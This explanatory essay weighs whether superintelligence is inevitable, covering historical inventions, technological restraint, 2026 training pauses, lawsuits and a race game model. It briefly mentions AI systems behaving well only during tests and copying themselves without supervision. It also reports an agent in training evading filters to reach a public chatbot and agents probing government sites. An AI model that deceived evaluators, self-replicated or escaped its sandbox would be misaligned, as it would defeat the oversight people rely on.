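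Breeders can select only for behaviour they see, and an AI system that understood how people were testing it might behave well only during the tests. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already need selfish aims, so the deception can't explain how selection produced those aims. This reply works against Hendrycks's argument, but it sets aside the possibility that AI could acquire dangerous aims in some other way. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed lethal AI much as some people breed fighting dogs. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich would share many of Hendrycks's fears.

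None of this is a reason to expect capability to stop rising, since developers deliberately select for it. Racehorse breeders keep selecting for speed because their rivals do. No single breeder can end the contest by dropping out, but a law against horse racing could end it.

### Inventions made twice

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that the future is fixed. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and claim that people can delay its arrival but not prevent it. Their conclusion is about AI that fully replaces human workers, which needn't be superintelligent, but the same reasoning would apply to superintelligence.

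Much of their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time:

- In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium.
- In 1937, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart.
- On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

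Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions appear soon after they become possible. By their estimate, the computing power needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. They add that separate societies reach similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, already had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a professional army.

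Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had never been born, people would still have had telephones. But nobody was trying to stop Bell, Gray, Hall or Héroult, so their cases don't show what happens when governments forbid work on a problem. A list of inventions also leaves out anything people could have built but didn't, just as a list of traits that evolved repeatedly leaves out the failures.

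Separate societies also reached similar solutions at very different times. People in Mesopotamia began writing roughly two thousand years before anyone in Mexico did. If AI were delayed by two thousand years, its eventual arrival could still have been inevitable, but the delay would matter a great deal to everyone alive today.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago (2025) rejects this degree of determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies arrive first. The order can matter even if two inventions are bound to appear. For example, it would be better to have reliable ways of detecting deception in AI before building systems that are good at deceiving.

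### Technologies that people held back

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and countries around the world have refrained from cloning people. Barnett and colleagues think we can learn little about AI from either of these apparent cases of restraint.

Countries could give up nuclear power fairly easily because coal, gas, oil and dams also produce electricity. Human cloning has no such substitute, but a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for the clones to grow up and do any science. Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like an exception, but say that one generation of restraint is too short to prove much. They predict that restraint will fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them.

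Nuclear weapons are mixed evidence on whether competition makes a technology inevitable. More than 80 years after the first test, only nine countries have them, though many others have the money and scientists to build them. One reason is that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Boudry and Friederich note that regulators can concentrate on the few facilities that produce these materials, and that governments have offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. So countries can limit the spread of a technology even when it offers an enormous military advantage, if it depends on something scarce that inspectors can monitor. But countries didn't prevent the first bomb, and preventing the first superintelligence might be what matters.

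Encryption had no such bottleneck. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and tried to restrict it. According to Barnett and colleagues, the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

AI has something in common with each of these cases:

| | What people lose by holding back | What inspectors could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Little for decades | Laboratories and clinics |
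| Nuclear power | Little where other fuels are cheap | Reactors and fuel |
| Nuclear weapons | A large military advantage | Enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| Strong encryption | Private communication and secure trade | Almost nothing |
| Superintelligence | Possibly a very large advantage over rivals | Large data centres and advanced chips, until training becomes cheap |

People who gave up superintelligence could still use existing AI for a lot of useful work, so they would lose much less than if they gave up AI altogether, as long as rivals held back too. Training the most capable models also takes enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than encryption software. But anyone who steals a finished model can copy it as easily as any other file. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so a limit on computing power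 would have to become stricter over time to keep working.

### Restraint and spending in 2026

An OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but on 20 September 2026 it found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and their use of tools. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes offline training environments and reports that the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

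The pause in development was OpenAI's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. In August, the company had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and introduced a monitoring system. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

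These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without its rivals agreeing to do the same. In August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the delays were small. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so if every developer had stopped for those 11 days in September, the trend would have fallen behind by about a tenth of a doubling. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a company that loses a sixth of its usable computing power to monitoring falls about seven weeks behind. Companies have shown that they will accept delays of this size for safety, but nobody has tested whether they would accept a delay of a year.

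Four nonprofits sought a much longer halt in a lawsuit filed on 12 November, which asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems, in violation of California's unfair competition law. They also argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

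A court order against all five companies would deal with part of Vinge's problem, because none of them would lose ground to the other four. But it wouldn't bind developers in China, and fear of losing to China is the main reason the Trump administration has given for avoiding large-scale regulation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Other plaintiffs want less. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Filing a lawsuit is easy, so these cases show only that people are trying to stop or slow development. It's too early to say whether they can.

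But the largest technology companies have a strong financial reason to oppose a halt. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported that month. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. A company that has signed a 30-year lease has to pay the rent whether or not it trains a better model, though it could use the building to run the models it already has. These commitments make a halt more expensive and less likely, but not impossible. The spending also depends on lenders and shareholders, who could change their minds, and the building boom has already left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they bring in.

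### Eventually, soon, or whatever people do

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean that someone will build it eventually, that someone will build it soon, or that no policy could prevent it. The evidence for each claim is different.

Suppose governments agree on a ban that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year. The ban has about a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years, a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. Superintelligence would then be unlikely soon but very likely eventually, provided that it's possible and civilisation survives. This assumes the risk stays the same each year, and a ban might become more secure as people got used to it. Still, the example shows how someone can believe that superintelligence will eventually be built and also think that policy matters enormously.

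Barnett and colleagues mostly defend the claim that superintelligence will arrive eventually. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and deny only that people can give it up for good. The case that superintelligence will arrive soon rests on recent progress and investment, and government intervention could change both.

The claim that no policy could prevent superintelligence is the hardest to defend, because a single workable policy would refute it. Vinge's argument applies to bans that leave some rivals free to keep building. It doesn't show that a treaty with inspections and limits on chips would fail, and nobody has tried one. Such a treaty may be very unlikely, since governments distrust each other and the rewards for cheating could be huge. But if superintelligence arrives because governments chose not to sign a treaty, its arrival was probable rather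 than inevitable.

### How believing in a race can start one

Whether a developer should hold back often depends on what it expects others to do. Suppose there are two developers, and each values the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **You race** | 6 | 4 |

Let q be the probability a developer assigns to its rival racing. Holding back is worth 10(1 − q) on average, and racing is worth 6(1 − q) + 4q, so holding back is better if q is below 50 percent and racing is better if q is above it. With the same technology and payoffs, both developers hold back and get 10 if each thinks q is 30 percent, but both race and get 4 if each thinks it is 70 percent.

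If someone persuades both developers that the race is inevitable, they will race, and the prediction will seem correct. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. As a small example, Barnett and colleagues tell readers that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, then invite software engineers to apply for jobs.

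What each developer expects its rival to do matters less if winning alone is worth more than a shared halt. If the 6 in the table were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the developers would need an enforced agreement to avoid it. Vinge seems to have had this situation in mind. It may describe someone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance, but it is a worse fit for a developer who thinks the technology could kill everyone, including the winner. Swenson reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that some heads of AI companies have supported slowing down.

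People may also believe in a race because there is one, and a developer that wrongly assumes its rivals have stopped gets the worst outcome in the table. Developers therefore need evidence of what their rivals are doing, such as data centre inspections or records of where advanced chips go, rather than optimism alone. If such evidence lowered q from 70 percent to 30 percent, holding back would become the better choice for both developers.
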